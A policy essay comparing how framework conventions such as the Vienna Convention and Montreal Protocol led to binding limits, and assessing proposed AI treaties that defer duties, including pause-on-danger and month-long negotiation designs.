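Twenty-four states and the European Community signed on the first day. Gehring observes that they were fewer than half of the states that attended but included most of the major polluters. The states had left some hard questions for later, including what to do about a party that broke the rules, which the parties were to take up at their first meeting.

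### How the limits tightened

The parties began revising the Protocol before it entered into force. Gehring reports in *International Environmental Regimes* that a review started informally almost as soon as governments adopted the text. One expert panel reassessed the damage to the ozone layer, another reassessed its effects on people and wildlife, and both reported to a working group preparing new terms. By the time ministers met in London in June 1990, they shared evidence that their own experts had examined.

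| Meeting | Consumption of the main CFCs allowed in developed countries, as a share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, none from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, none from 1996 |

The treaty text in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium sets the halving for January 1995, three and a half years before the Montreal date. The parties therefore never voted on whether to cancel the 1998 cut, and its default clause was never tested. A further tightening set the final dates for developed countries, which Wikipedia's article on the Montreal Protocol gives as a 75 per cent cut by 1994 and a complete end by 1996. The parties could make these changes by adjustment because the CFCs were already on the Protocol's list.

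In London the parties also had to settle who would pay. In 1987 they had promised only to "facilitate" aid and access to new technology for developing countries. Those countries pressed for money and technology in the years that followed, according to a timeline in the University of Oregon's *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances*. The London amendment created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of giving up the chemicals. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund probably did more than the grace period to bring them in, because the grace period had been available since 1987.

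The parties tightened controls more slowly when the substitutes were poor. Farmers used methyl bromide, which also destroys ozone, to fumigate soil. According to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, the parties agreed in 1995 to halve its consumption by 2005 from a 1991 baseline. They later brought the complete phase-out in developed countries forward to 2005, but allowed exemptions for critical uses, under which American strawberry and tomato growers went on using the chemical for years. The same adjustment clause had worked for CFCs, but farmers had more difficulty than refrigerator makers in replacing the product, and the United States, which had led the campaign against CFCs, defended its growers.

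In Kigali in 2016 the parties extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced many of the older gases. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they trap heat. Developed countries agreed to cut them by 85 per cent by 2036, and most developing countries accepted a freeze from 2024 and an 80 per cent cut by 2045. Because HFCs were new to the treaty, the parties used an amendment, and each state decides whether to ratify it. They also agreed another deferred trade ban, which will apply from 2033 to states that have not joined the amendment. Deferral was easier to accept because the parties already had a fund, expert panels and almost thirty years of dealings with one another.

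Every member state of the United Nations has ratified both treaties. Countries had phased out 98 per cent of the controlled chemicals by 2010, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The 2022 assessment by the Protocol's scientific panel projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 over the rest of the world. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

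### How much the two-step form explains

Governments could have negotiated the Montreal Protocol without first adopting the Vienna Convention, because they negotiated it under a resolution that did not require a convention. As Gehring points out, the Protocol talks began long before the Convention was in force, so they took place within UNEP and not in the Convention's own conference of the parties. The Convention entered into force only in September 1988, a year after governments had adopted the Protocol.

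The Convention still helped in smaller ways. The Protocol relies on the Convention's rules for amendment, annexes and withdrawal and shares its secretariat, so the delegates in Montreal did not have to write these from scratch. The Convention also committed governments on paper to the idea that human activity might damage the ozone layer. At Leesburg, Benedick called the Vienna agreement a landmark approach (UNEP, 1986). He had reason to be polite, but the Convention did give people who wanted limits an agreed text to cite.

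#### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply each spring. The discovery alarmed the public, but it does not fully explain what followed, because nobody yet knew the cause. In his book on the negotiations, Benedick maintained that the ozone hole had little influence on the bargaining, which rested on computer models that had failed to predict it. Two weeks after the signing in Montreal, an American expedition provided the first strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was responsible.

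Benedick is reliable on what delegates argued about, but less so on why their ministers had become willing to pay. Press coverage of the ozone hole probably helped persuade them. The expedition's findings clearly mattered more to the tightening in 1990 than to the first protocol. This fits Gehring's argument that negotiators need less certainty than people suppose, provided they agree on how to read the evidence they have.

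#### Substitutes and the companies that sold them

Producers changed course without accepting the science. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them, and the industry's main American lobby came out for international limits on the growth of CFCs. According to the Centre for Public Impact, DuPont still told the United States Congress in 1987 that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis, and its chairman later wrote to the Senate that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts.

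Its motives were partly defensive. According to the University of Oregon's timeline, Congress was threatening to cut CFCs unilaterally and restrict trade, and an article in the Church Times suggests that companies may have feared lawsuits. American firms facing rules at home had good reason to want the same rules for their European competitors. A company with a head start on substitutes could also expect to sell them. After an international panel found that ozone was also falling over much of the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced in March 1988, within weeks of its chairman's letter, that it would stop making CFCs.

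The substitutes explain much of the speed, but in 1987 they did not exist on a commercial scale for most uses. Companies developed them because they expected a binding limit, and governments accepted the limit because they expected substitutes. Most industries could meet the first step in the schedule, which allowed each side to act before it was sure of the other.

#### The American calculation

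According to the Church Times article, the US Environmental Protection Agency forecast that unchecked ozone loss would cause 40 million additional cases of skin cancer and 800,000 deaths among Americans over 88 years. In 1988 the agency estimated that carrying out the Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion.

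The economist Scott Barrett emphasises these figures in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). In the signing calculation above, immediate action was worthwhile if the chance of the danger exceeded the ratio of cost to harm avoided, which here is 21/3,600, or about 0.6 per cent. Even if the United States acted alone, the threshold would be only 1.5 per cent. On these numbers, it did not need a deferred treaty to make protection worthwhile. The numbers depend heavily on the value the agency put on deaths far in the future, but action would still be worthwhile if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

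This helps explain why a conservative administration took the lead. Ronald Reagan was the first head of state to endorse the Protocol, and the Senate approved it unanimously, as Benedick (2005) told a Senate committee. It is hard to imagine such support if the costs and benefits had been close. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) also credits thorough preparation, which gave the American delegation a clear strategy with support at home.

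#### Barrett's case for the trade ban

If one country gained so much, others might have been tempted to leave the cuts to it. Barrett argues that the trade measures removed this temptation by changing the other governments' incentives. In an invented example, giving up CFCs costs a country 5 and brings it a direct benefit of 1, so without a trade ban it is better off by 4 if it stays out. Now suppose that an outsider loses 8 in trade when the treaty covers the whole world market, and proportionally less when it covers only part. If members account for a share m of the market, staying out costs 8m, so the country will join once 8m is greater than 4, that is, once members account for more than half of the market.

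Each country waits for the rest until membership passes that point, after which each new member makes staying out worse for the countries still outside, so everyone joins. The entry-into-force condition mattered here because the Protocol could not start until its members accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. At that share, the loss from staying out in the example is about 5.3, which is past the tipping point.

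The threat of a trade ban also has to be believable, and trade sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett argues that members gained from this ban because it stopped production from moving abroad. Evidence that the threat worked is indirect, since a successful threat does not have to be carried out. The near-universal membership fits his theory, but a generous fund and cheap substitutes could also explain it.

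#### The case for the process

The policy scholar Edward Parson gives more weight to what happened after 1987. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), he argues that the technology panels, staffed largely by engineers from the industries that used CFCs, kept finding that companies could replace the chemicals sooner than expected. The parties tightened the limits accordingly, which led more engineers to look for replacements. The Foreign Service Journal similarly calls the Protocol's ability to take in new information perhaps its greatest strength. Trade measures cannot explain this tightening, because they give countries a reason to join but do not determine how deep the next cut should be.

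American self-interest and the prospect of substitutes best explain why there was a protocol in 1987. Trade rules and the fund explain why nearly everyone joined it, and the review process explains why a 50 per cent cut became a ban within five years. The Vienna Convention explains the least. Deferral mattered mainly within the Protocol, where governments that would not yet accept a ban agreed to a modest first limit, a stricter one that would follow by default, and a procedure for voting to go further. This supports Matz-Lück's caution about the framework form.

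### Clauses a drafter could copy

Each of these clauses worked under conditions that another subject may not offer.

- An instruction to keep negotiating, with a convenor and a target year. The Vienna resolution relied on UNEP, which could call governments together before the Convention was law, and on a handful of governments determined to get limits.
- A baseline in the past. The parties could use 1986 because producers kept sales records, and even then the Protocol had to accept "best possible estimates" from countries without data.
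- One limit for a weighted group. Scientists had to agree roughly how harmful each gas was, and the parties had to be willing to revise the weights.
- A cut that takes effect by default. It needed a quantity that governments could measure, a date distant enough for companies to prepare and an expert review before the date arrived.
- Votes weighted by consumption. These reassured the largest consumers that a crowd of small states could not impose costs on them. If one party holds more than a third of the total, though, it can veto a decision that requires two-thirds.
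- A start date tied to a share of the problem. Consumption in 1986 was concentrated in the United States, Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union, and all of them were willing to join. One unwilling giant could have stopped the treaty.
- A grace period with a ceiling. It was safe only because substitutes became cheap and the fund helped to pay for them before the poorer countries had built large industries around CFCs.
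- A trade ban on outsiders. Customs officers could identify the chemicals and many of the products, outsiders needed the members' market, and members benefited from enforcing the ban. A product that crosses borders unseen would defeat it.
- Adjustment by vote. Governments accepted it for chemicals that they already knew and expected to abandon, and they kept ratification for anything new.
- Expert panels on a fixed timetable. The panels needed engineers who knew what industry could do, and their reports had effect because the parties could act on them within months.

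## Getting the later protocols: the record of other framework conventions

The ozone treaties went from a framework to binding limits in less than four years. Governments have usually been much slower. The table covers seven other agreements that left specific duties for later. Years in brackets show when an agreement took effect.

| Framework, with year of adoption | Later agreements | Years after the framework | Did the main polluters or powers join? |
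|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range air pollution, 1979 | Sulphur 1985 (1987), nitrogen oxides 1988 (1991), five more on pollutants 1991–1999 (1997–2005) | 6 to 20 | Britain, Poland and the United States stayed out of the first sulphur protocol. By 2015 Russia had ratified none adopted after 1990 |
| Certain conventional weapons, 1980 | Three protocols adopted with it, then blinding lasers 1995 (1998) and explosive remnants of war 2003 (2006) | 0, 15 and 23 | The United States, Russia and China all accepted the laser ban |
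| Climate, 1992 | Kyoto Protocol 1997 (2005), Paris Agreement 2015 (2016) | 5 and 23 | The United States never ratified Kyoto and has left Paris |
| Biological diversity, 1992 | Cartagena Protocol 2000 (2003), Nagoya Protocol 2010 (2014) | 8 and 18 | The United States is outside the convention and both protocols |
| Tobacco, 2003 | Illicit trade 2012 (2018) | 9 | The United States is outside both |
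| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | None | – | Only the European Union had ratified by September 2026 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Annex on sharing pathogens, unfinished | – | Not yet open for signature |

The air pollution parties also adopted a protocol in 1984, but it only shared out the cost of monitoring. Excluding that protocol, the first later protocol under each of the five older conventions was adopted five to fifteen years after the framework and took effect eight to eighteen years after it. Ratification caused much of the delay, taking eight years for the Kyoto Protocol.

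Some of these protocols also did not address the main problem. The biodiversity convention aims to conserve species and habitats, but the Cartagena Protocol covers trade in living modified organisms, and the Nagoya Protocol covers sharing the profits from genetic resources. The parties have adopted only non-binding targets for the loss of nature. The tobacco protocol deals with smuggling, while the convention lets each party decide how far to use taxes to reduce smoking.

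The parties to the climate convention agreed on binding limits in the Kyoto Protocol but later abandoned that approach. Kyoto required cuts only from developed countries, and the United States refused to ratify it. *Politicization conflicts in global climate governance* describes how the United States and the European Union fought over Kyoto until both made concessions and replaced it with the Paris Agreement, under which every country pledges its own target. Zaki, Wabnitz and Ryfisch (2026), in *Borrowing the Rulebook*, credit the climate talks with a near-universal framework but find persistent gaps in ambition, finance and implementation. Ten years after Paris, Bauer and Zelli (2025), in *Rethinking climate negotiations*, judged that implementation lagged far behind.

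### Air pollution: many protocols, uneven membership

In 1979 the countries of Europe and North America wanted a treaty on pollution that drifts across borders, but Britain and West Germany opposed targets for sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. The resulting convention commits its parties only to "endeavour to limit" air pollution. Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, argues that this vagueness helped by keeping the polluting states in the talks.

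In 1984 Sweden and other willing states went ahead without the rest and declared that they would cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. This "30% Club" shamed governments that would not promise the same. A year later the convention's first sulphur protocol copied the figure, measuring the cut from 1980 levels. West Germany had changed sides in 1982, when its foresters were reporting dying trees. Britain, Poland, Spain, Yugoslavia and the United States did not join the protocol.

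Twelve states tried the same approach with nitrogen oxides in 1988, promising a 30 per cent cut by 1998, but only three achieved it. Byrne suggests that the sulphur declaration worked because governments wanted it to lead to a binding rule, whereas campaign groups had pushed hardest for the nitrogen declaration. The source of the pollution probably mattered too, since most sulphur comes from a limited number of large chimneys, while much nitrogen oxide pollution comes from millions of vehicles.

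Equal percentage cuts also did not account for where the pollution fell, so in the 1990s the parties began to base their targets on "critical loads", the amounts of pollution that places can absorb without significant known harm. Scientists mapped these loads across Europe, and a computer model estimated the cheapest combination of national cuts that would reduce the excess. Governments then weakened the targets by leaving the most sensitive 5 per cent of each map square out of the calculation and agreeing, in the second sulphur protocol of 1994, to close only 60 per cent of the remaining gap. For a forest that can absorb 10 units and receives 60, closing 60 per cent of the gap removes 30 units and leaves the forest with three times what it can absorb.

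Germany and the Nordic countries accepted sulphur cuts of about 80 per cent from 1980 levels by 2000, and Britain and France accepted similar cuts by 2010. The model showed that cuts in Poland would be especially cost-effective, so Poland's target was about 66 per cent by 2010, even though its economy was weak and its government was still rebuilding the state after communism. The air pollution parties never set up a fund like the ozone parties' to help poorer countries pay for cuts, and many of the heavily polluting countries of eastern Europe stayed out.

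States took longer to ratify the protocols as the duties in them grew. The two pollution protocols of the 1980s each took effect a little over two years after adoption, while the five of the 1990s took between four and six years.

It is hard to say how much of the cleaner air is due to the protocols. The parties met the 30 per cent sulphur target, but scholars whom Byrne cites attribute this mainly to the decline of heavy industry and to energy policies adopted for other reasons. From 1992 the European Union's own laws, which a court could enforce, drove policy in its member states. Byrne also finds that amendments adopted in 2012, amid austerity, went little beyond what governments expected to happen anyway. He still thinks the convention helped states reach agreement on contentious matters. Its more certain achievements are shared measurements, better reporting and a model for others. Its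 protocols on persistent chemicals and heavy metals contributed to global treaties on those chemicals and on mercury.

### Conventional weapons: the laser ban and the autonomous weapons talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention contains only general provisions, and the bans are in its protocols. Negotiators adopted the first three protocols with the convention in 1980, covering mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. A state had to accept at least two protocols to join.

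A ban on blinding lasers followed at the parties' first review conference in October 1995, fifteen years after the framework, though formal talks on lasers had taken less than two years. Few armies had such weapons, and none depended on them. The Red Cross had assembled medical evidence about the injuries, and the United States, which had been developing blinding lasers, adopted a policy against them shortly before the conference.

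The protocol was also narrow. It forbids using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can damage eyes by accident. Governments were therefore giving up a weapon that they could describe in a sentence and could do without.

Autonomous weapons are harder on both counts. Once a person switches them on, they select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that the term describes what a weapon does, not what it looks like. A drone may fall inside or outside the definition depending on how its operator uses it. Armies are also building autonomy into more of their systems, so a ban would take away something they already value.

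After more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding. Seven states, led by Brazil and Austria among others, then asked the November 2026 review conference to open treaty negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Diplomats said Russia's procedural objections had led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

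The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief called the mandate a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

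The consensus rule explains part of the deadlock, because any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision. In October, 163 states, more than the convention has parties, had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. The parties to the air pollution convention also preferred consensus, but their reluctant members let the others go ahead and did not ratify. That convention has therefore produced more protocols, with gaps in their membership, while the weapons convention has produced fewer, though the major powers joined its laser ban.

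States that want stricter rules can also negotiate a separate treaty. When the weapons convention's parties tightened their rules on mines in 1996 but did not ban them, Canada and others wrote a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty the next year. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Some observers and former military officials now suggest a similar route for autonomous weapons, InfoCom reports. Villalobos and Maas note that campaigners cite both the laser ban and the mine ban as models. Following the laser ban would require the consent of the states that are now objecting, while a treaty like the mine ban would go ahead without them.

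### Two agreements that have not started

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted a framework convention on AI in May 2024. The convention requires states to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its signatories include the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that by September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one. The European Parliament had approved that ratification by 455 votes to 101, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*.

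The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio describes, calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty in binding form that so far works mainly as a signal. Governments gained the prestige of supporting it when they signed. Ratifying would create work for them at home and start a conference of the parties to interpret the text and monitor how they carry it out. Villalobos and Maas add that the convention's duties mostly repeat existing international rules and that it makes exceptions for private actors and national defence. Such light duties should make ratification easy, but they also give ministers little reason to hurry. The climate convention, which faced far more opposition, took effect in less than two years.

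The World Health Assembly adopted the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left out the hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of studying them. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*).

Negotiators were due to present the annex in May 2026 but asked for more time. Developing countries fear handing over samples and genetic sequences with no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines. Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences, which would make it hard to hold a company to any promise, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. In September delegates were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and who should run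 its advisory group. Some told Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. After another round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications.

### The stalemate that the protocol talks inherit

Matz-Lück's point about stalemate helps explain this slowness. Governments that settle for a framework have usually failed to agree on specific limits, and they bring the same objections to the protocol talks. Villalobos and Maas think this may also explain why most framework conventions have weak enforcement mechanisms.

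Britain opposed sulphur targets in 1979, stayed out of the protocol in 1985 and accepted a large cut only in 1994, with extra time to make it, when its power companies were already replacing coal with gas. The United States refused fixed limits on greenhouse gases in 1992 and then refused to ratify them after Kyoto. West Germany moved much sooner on sulphur, but damage to its own forests did more to persuade it than the talks did. In these cases governments kept their positions until the costs or the visible harm changed. The framework helped because a forum and shared data were already in place when that happened.

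The legal scholar Timothy Meyer sees a more active role for such forums. Villalobos and Maas summarise his view as being that they limit a state's freedom to choose its negotiating partners on each issue, which assures every member of a place in future talks. That assurance can persuade a hesitant state to join. If the forum decides by consensus, however, a place in the talks also gives that state a veto, as supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have found.

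Five older conventions and the ozone treaties make only six cases, which is too few to estimate a success rate. Any average would also depend on whether a protocol on smuggling counts as much as a limit on sulphur. Nobody can observe how the same governments would have handled the same problem without a framework.

The choice of cases can also bias the results in either direction. Suppose governments attach frameworks to ten problems and would have solved three of them anyway, because substitutes were cheap or the weapon was of little use. Those three get protocols, and the frameworks appear to have succeeded three times without having caused anything. But if Matz-Lück is right that governments use frameworks for the hardest problems and ordinary treaties for easier ones, frameworks would look slower than ordinary treaties even if they sped up every negotiation. The evidence does support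 the caution that a drafter who expects a danger within five years should not count on a later protocol arriving before it.

### Remedies for slow protocols

The list of required protocols that Villalobos and Maas propose could carry deadlines, but deadlines have a mixed record. In 1995 the climate parties set a 1997 deadline for agreeing on limits, and they met it at Kyoto. The biodiversity convention required its parties to consider a protocol on modified organisms. Their talks collapsed in Cartagena in 1999, and they finished the text in Montreal a year later. The pandemic negotiators missed their deadline and received an extension.

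Missing a deadline for a protocol usually has no consequences. Drafters could change this by writing a modest fallback limit into the convention, to apply until the parties agree on a protocol. They could also allow a two-thirds majority to adopt a protocol once the deadline has passed, while leaving each state free not to ratify it. If the 100 or so countries that wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons are all parties to the weapons convention, they would have had enough votes to adopt a protocol under this rule. The major military powers could still have stayed out, and some would probably have refused to join a convention with such a clause.

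Another remedy is to negotiate the first protocol together with the framework, as governments did for conventional weapons in 1980. The United Nations is trying this with its convention on international tax cooperation, drafting two protocols alongside the main text. A government can then trade a concession in one document for a gain in the other, and it knows more about what it is joining. But any stalemate over the protocol also comes earlier. The Pandemic Agreement partly follows this method, because governments cannot sign it until they agree on the annex. Developing countries kept their bargaining power, since no government can join until their claim to vaccines is settled, but the parts that everyone has already accepted are delayed as well.

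The tobacco convention shows how the hybrid form that Villalobos and Maas favour can work. It required parties to put health warnings on at least 30 per cent of the main surfaces of cigarette packets within three years, and to ban tobacco advertising within five, as far as their constitutions allowed. Parties had these duties well before the convention had a protocol.

A framework convention secures early whatever governments are ready to accept, but it does little to bring agreement on the disputed part, which may never come. Governments adopted the Basel Convention's protocol on liability in 1999, but 25 years later too few had ratified it for it to take effect.

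## Comparing the AI treaty drafts that defer their duties

If the drafters of a treaty on advanced AI defer its disputed duties, those duties may also never take effect. Some researchers would write a framework now and a safety protocol soon afterwards, while others would have governments accept a limit today that starts only when experts see danger. Two drafts reject deferral and would restrict AI development as soon as they entered into force. Governments have adopted none of these texts, so a reader can judge them only by their design: which duties bind on the first day, which are deferred, who decides when the deferred duties start and what happens then.

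### Leaving the limits to a protocol

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a convention that would require very little of its members at first. The paper was written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Governments would agree on an objective, "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity, and on principles such as proportionality and preparedness. They would set up a conference of the parties, with procedures for reviewing progress and settling disputes. The paper suggests leaving other institutions to separate protocols so that governments can agree quickly.

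The paper lists nine possible protocols, on subjects from access to AI tools to military use and the possible emergence of sentient AI. One would share the income that AI generates. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that governments and companies are more likely to accept and honour a promise to share this income if they make it before the money exists. They probably would accept it more readily while they don't know who will gain most, but it is less clear that they would honour it, since whoever ends up with the money will have a strong incentive to keep it.

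The protocol on public safety should come first, they argue, because AI could cause millions or even billions of deaths, might do so within a few years, and threatens every society. Each party would promise not to allow, anywhere under its control, an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to the world. The protocol would sort systems into four tiers:

- Systems with negligible global risk would face no common rules.
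- Systems with manageable risk would need a licence. National governments could issue it, but under common standards, such as outside safety tests and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- Systems with higher but tolerable risk could exist only in one international laboratory, so that companies and countries would not cut corners to beat each other.
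- Nobody could develop systems with unacceptable risk until safety methods had improved enough to move them down a tier.

A scientific commission would assess the risks, and where scientists disagreed, regulators would use the most cautious reasonable estimate. A council would make the political decisions, including where to set the boundaries between tiers and how to enforce them. A separate agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance.

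This design defers its burdens twice. The limits don't bind governments until they ratify the protocol, and the upper tiers then have little effect until somebody wants to build a system that belongs there. In the paper's first scenario, AI advances slowly and researchers learn to control it, so few systems would leave the lower tiers and governments would need only basic common standards. In the second, AI advances quickly without reliable means of control, so many of the most advanced systems would have to stay in the joint laboratory, and even the laboratory would refrain from training the most powerful ones.

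The council's power is the difficult part, because it could confine a company's best product to a laboratory the company does not own, without asking any parliament for new consent. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to be bound by votes in this way only for familiar chemicals. The paper does not specify the council's members or its voting rule, which a large AI power would probably ask about first. The timetable is also hard to believe. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the framework and the safety protocol as soon as possible, starting with a core group of states if necessary, but apart from the ozone treaties, the older framework conventions took at least five years to produce a protocol that limited anything.

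Villalobos and Maas would reduce that delay by putting firm duties into the convention itself wherever states already agree. They cite UN General Assembly resolutions as evidence that governments want AI to respect human rights, benefit everyone and be "safe, secure, and trustworthy". They also see growing agreement that some kinds of AI should be illegal, such as highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, that may pursue goals their makers did not intend, or that people could easily misuse.

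An existing or new institution would verify compliance with these duties immediately. If governments refused, the convention could at least establish simple checks, which the conference of the parties could strengthen without a protocol. Members could also make access to their markets, or to some of the benefits of AI, conditional on compliance. The other subjects would go on the list of required protocols.

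The hybrid's weak point is that states may agree on less than their support for a General Assembly resolution suggests, because a government gives up almost nothing by supporting one. AI developers are working hard to improve long-range planning, so a ban on it would require a large sacrifice today and would surely be disputed. Without such bans, the firm part of the hybrid would consist mostly of reporting and verification, which would still be worth having because a later limit could not work without them.

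Another reason Villalobos and Maas prefer one broad convention is their fear that two rival treaties could emerge. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with duties light enough to preserve their lead, while China led a group of poorer countries that wanted strict rules on risk and a share of the benefits. A single framework could promise something to both sides. Having one framework also matters for deferral, because a pause that bound only one bloc would give the other a chance to catch up.

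### Pausing when safety institutes find danger

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in late 2024. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would promise to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set this threshold. The Observatory considered all existing systems far below it, so a government could have signed without restricting anyone at the time. Developers of more general AI could carry on if they showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control of their model was below a set limit, for which the Observatory suggested 0.002 per cent. The proposal contained little else, and for verification it relied on the most powerful signatories' interest in checking on one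 another.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the other proposals and then turned the Observatory's promise into the outline of a treaty. A developer would come under supervision when a model's training compute passed a threshold, which the institutes would set and revise. The institutes would test any model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that its development paused.

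This version covers risks from malicious use and other malfunctions as well as from loss of control, and it applies to both military and civilian models. It would not exempt the joint laboratory that Cass-Beggs and colleagues favour. Governments would also have to monitor the supply of computing power. Cloud companies would verify their customers' identities and report how much computing power they used. Officials would track AI chips through customs records, financial data and sales reports, and use remote sensing and inspections to look for undeclared data centres.

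Signing has therefore become more burdensome, and how much more depends on where the institutes set the compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose a risk to society. If the institutes chose a similar level, the leading developers would already be above it, so their audits would start at once and only the pause would be deferred.

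The pause rule is unclear about what happens when an institute tests a model and can't determine whether it poses an unacceptable risk, and a drafter should fix this. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does *not* pose such a risk, but their next sentence says states must pause development if the institutes determine that it does. An inconclusive test would therefore stop development if the first sentence governs, but not if the second does.

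That could easily be the usual result. Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom the paper cites, points out that a model that does badly on a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous, since it may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. The rule for undecided cases may therefore matter more than the threshold.

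The outline also does not settle whose finding counts. The deepest tests require security clearances and full access to the model, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. The paper concludes that institutes would probably need to recognise one another's results. In practice, an American institute would judge American models, and China would have to trust its results. China had no official institute when the paper appeared, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work. The outline has no rule for ending a pause either, and a government will want one before it agrees to start a pause.

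Scholefield and colleagues recommend that states introduce security and governance audits and customer checks at home now, without waiting for the treaty. They also want companies to report harm caused by AI, because the public may respond only to evidence of actual damage. These measures would give the institutes practice before a decision to pause depended on them.

### Stopping for a month to negotiate

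Forethought's plan for the start of an intelligence explosion requires the least agreement, because the United States could promise the month-long pause alone. Nothing would bind other countries beforehand, and the limits would have to come out of the talks that followed.

The expert panel that starts the month would consider technical tests of AI, figures on investment in the industry and measures of the wider economy, but would not be bound by them. According to the note, the month should start before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and before one country is so far ahead that threats from the others, such as withholding essential equipment, no longer work. But it should start late enough that politicians see an intelligence explosion as near and AI systems can give useful help with the negotiations.

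The note gives a political reason for having a threshold. AI will probably accelerate gradually, which would leave politicians with no particular day on which to act. A declared start would create one, and civil society could organise around it. Computer scientists could add pressure by forming a union whose members would stop research after the threshold if the United States broke its promise. The month could also be extended, or lead to narrower delays, such as a delay in claiming resources in space.

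The author considers several objections to the plan, and concedes that the League of Nations and the United Nations have both been fairly toothless. The author replies that narrower treaties have done better, naming the Montreal Protocol, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The comparison makes the plan look slightly more promising than it is, because the Montreal negotiators had years to prepare and could threaten countries outside the treaty with a trade ban.

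A leading country might also see no reason to pause. The author answers that a pause would make rivals less likely to steal model weights, interrupt the supply of chips or attack. The author adds that national leaders may fear for their own positions in an intelligence explosion, and that a month's delay would sacrifice little compared with the wealth to come. If the United States soon held overwhelming power, though, it could ignore the convention's agreements. The author replies that it might comply anyway, and that the negotiators could require further development to go through an international collaboration.

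The author admits that the plan could fail if the leading country were only a few months ahead, but expects its lead to be longer than the pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, the United States could have paused for a month in 2025 without losing its lead. A pause would also give rivals another month to steal, but the author expects them to gain more from joining the talks.

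Speed is a more serious difficulty. The plan suits an explosion that unfolds over several months or a few years, which the author thinks most likely. Ordinary politics could handle a slower one. For a faster one, the author suggests that states could agree in advance to pause as soon as AI crosses the threshold, which would make the plan a threshold-triggered treaty.

A reader of the note asked what would happen if no explosion came. Governments might wait for it while smaller dangers accumulated, or the panel might declare one too early because AI had passed some benchmark. The 2024 version of the conditional treaty has the same weaknesses. A duty tied to one dramatic event does nothing about harm that builds up slowly, and that is a reason to pair it with ordinary regulation.

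### Limits that would apply at once

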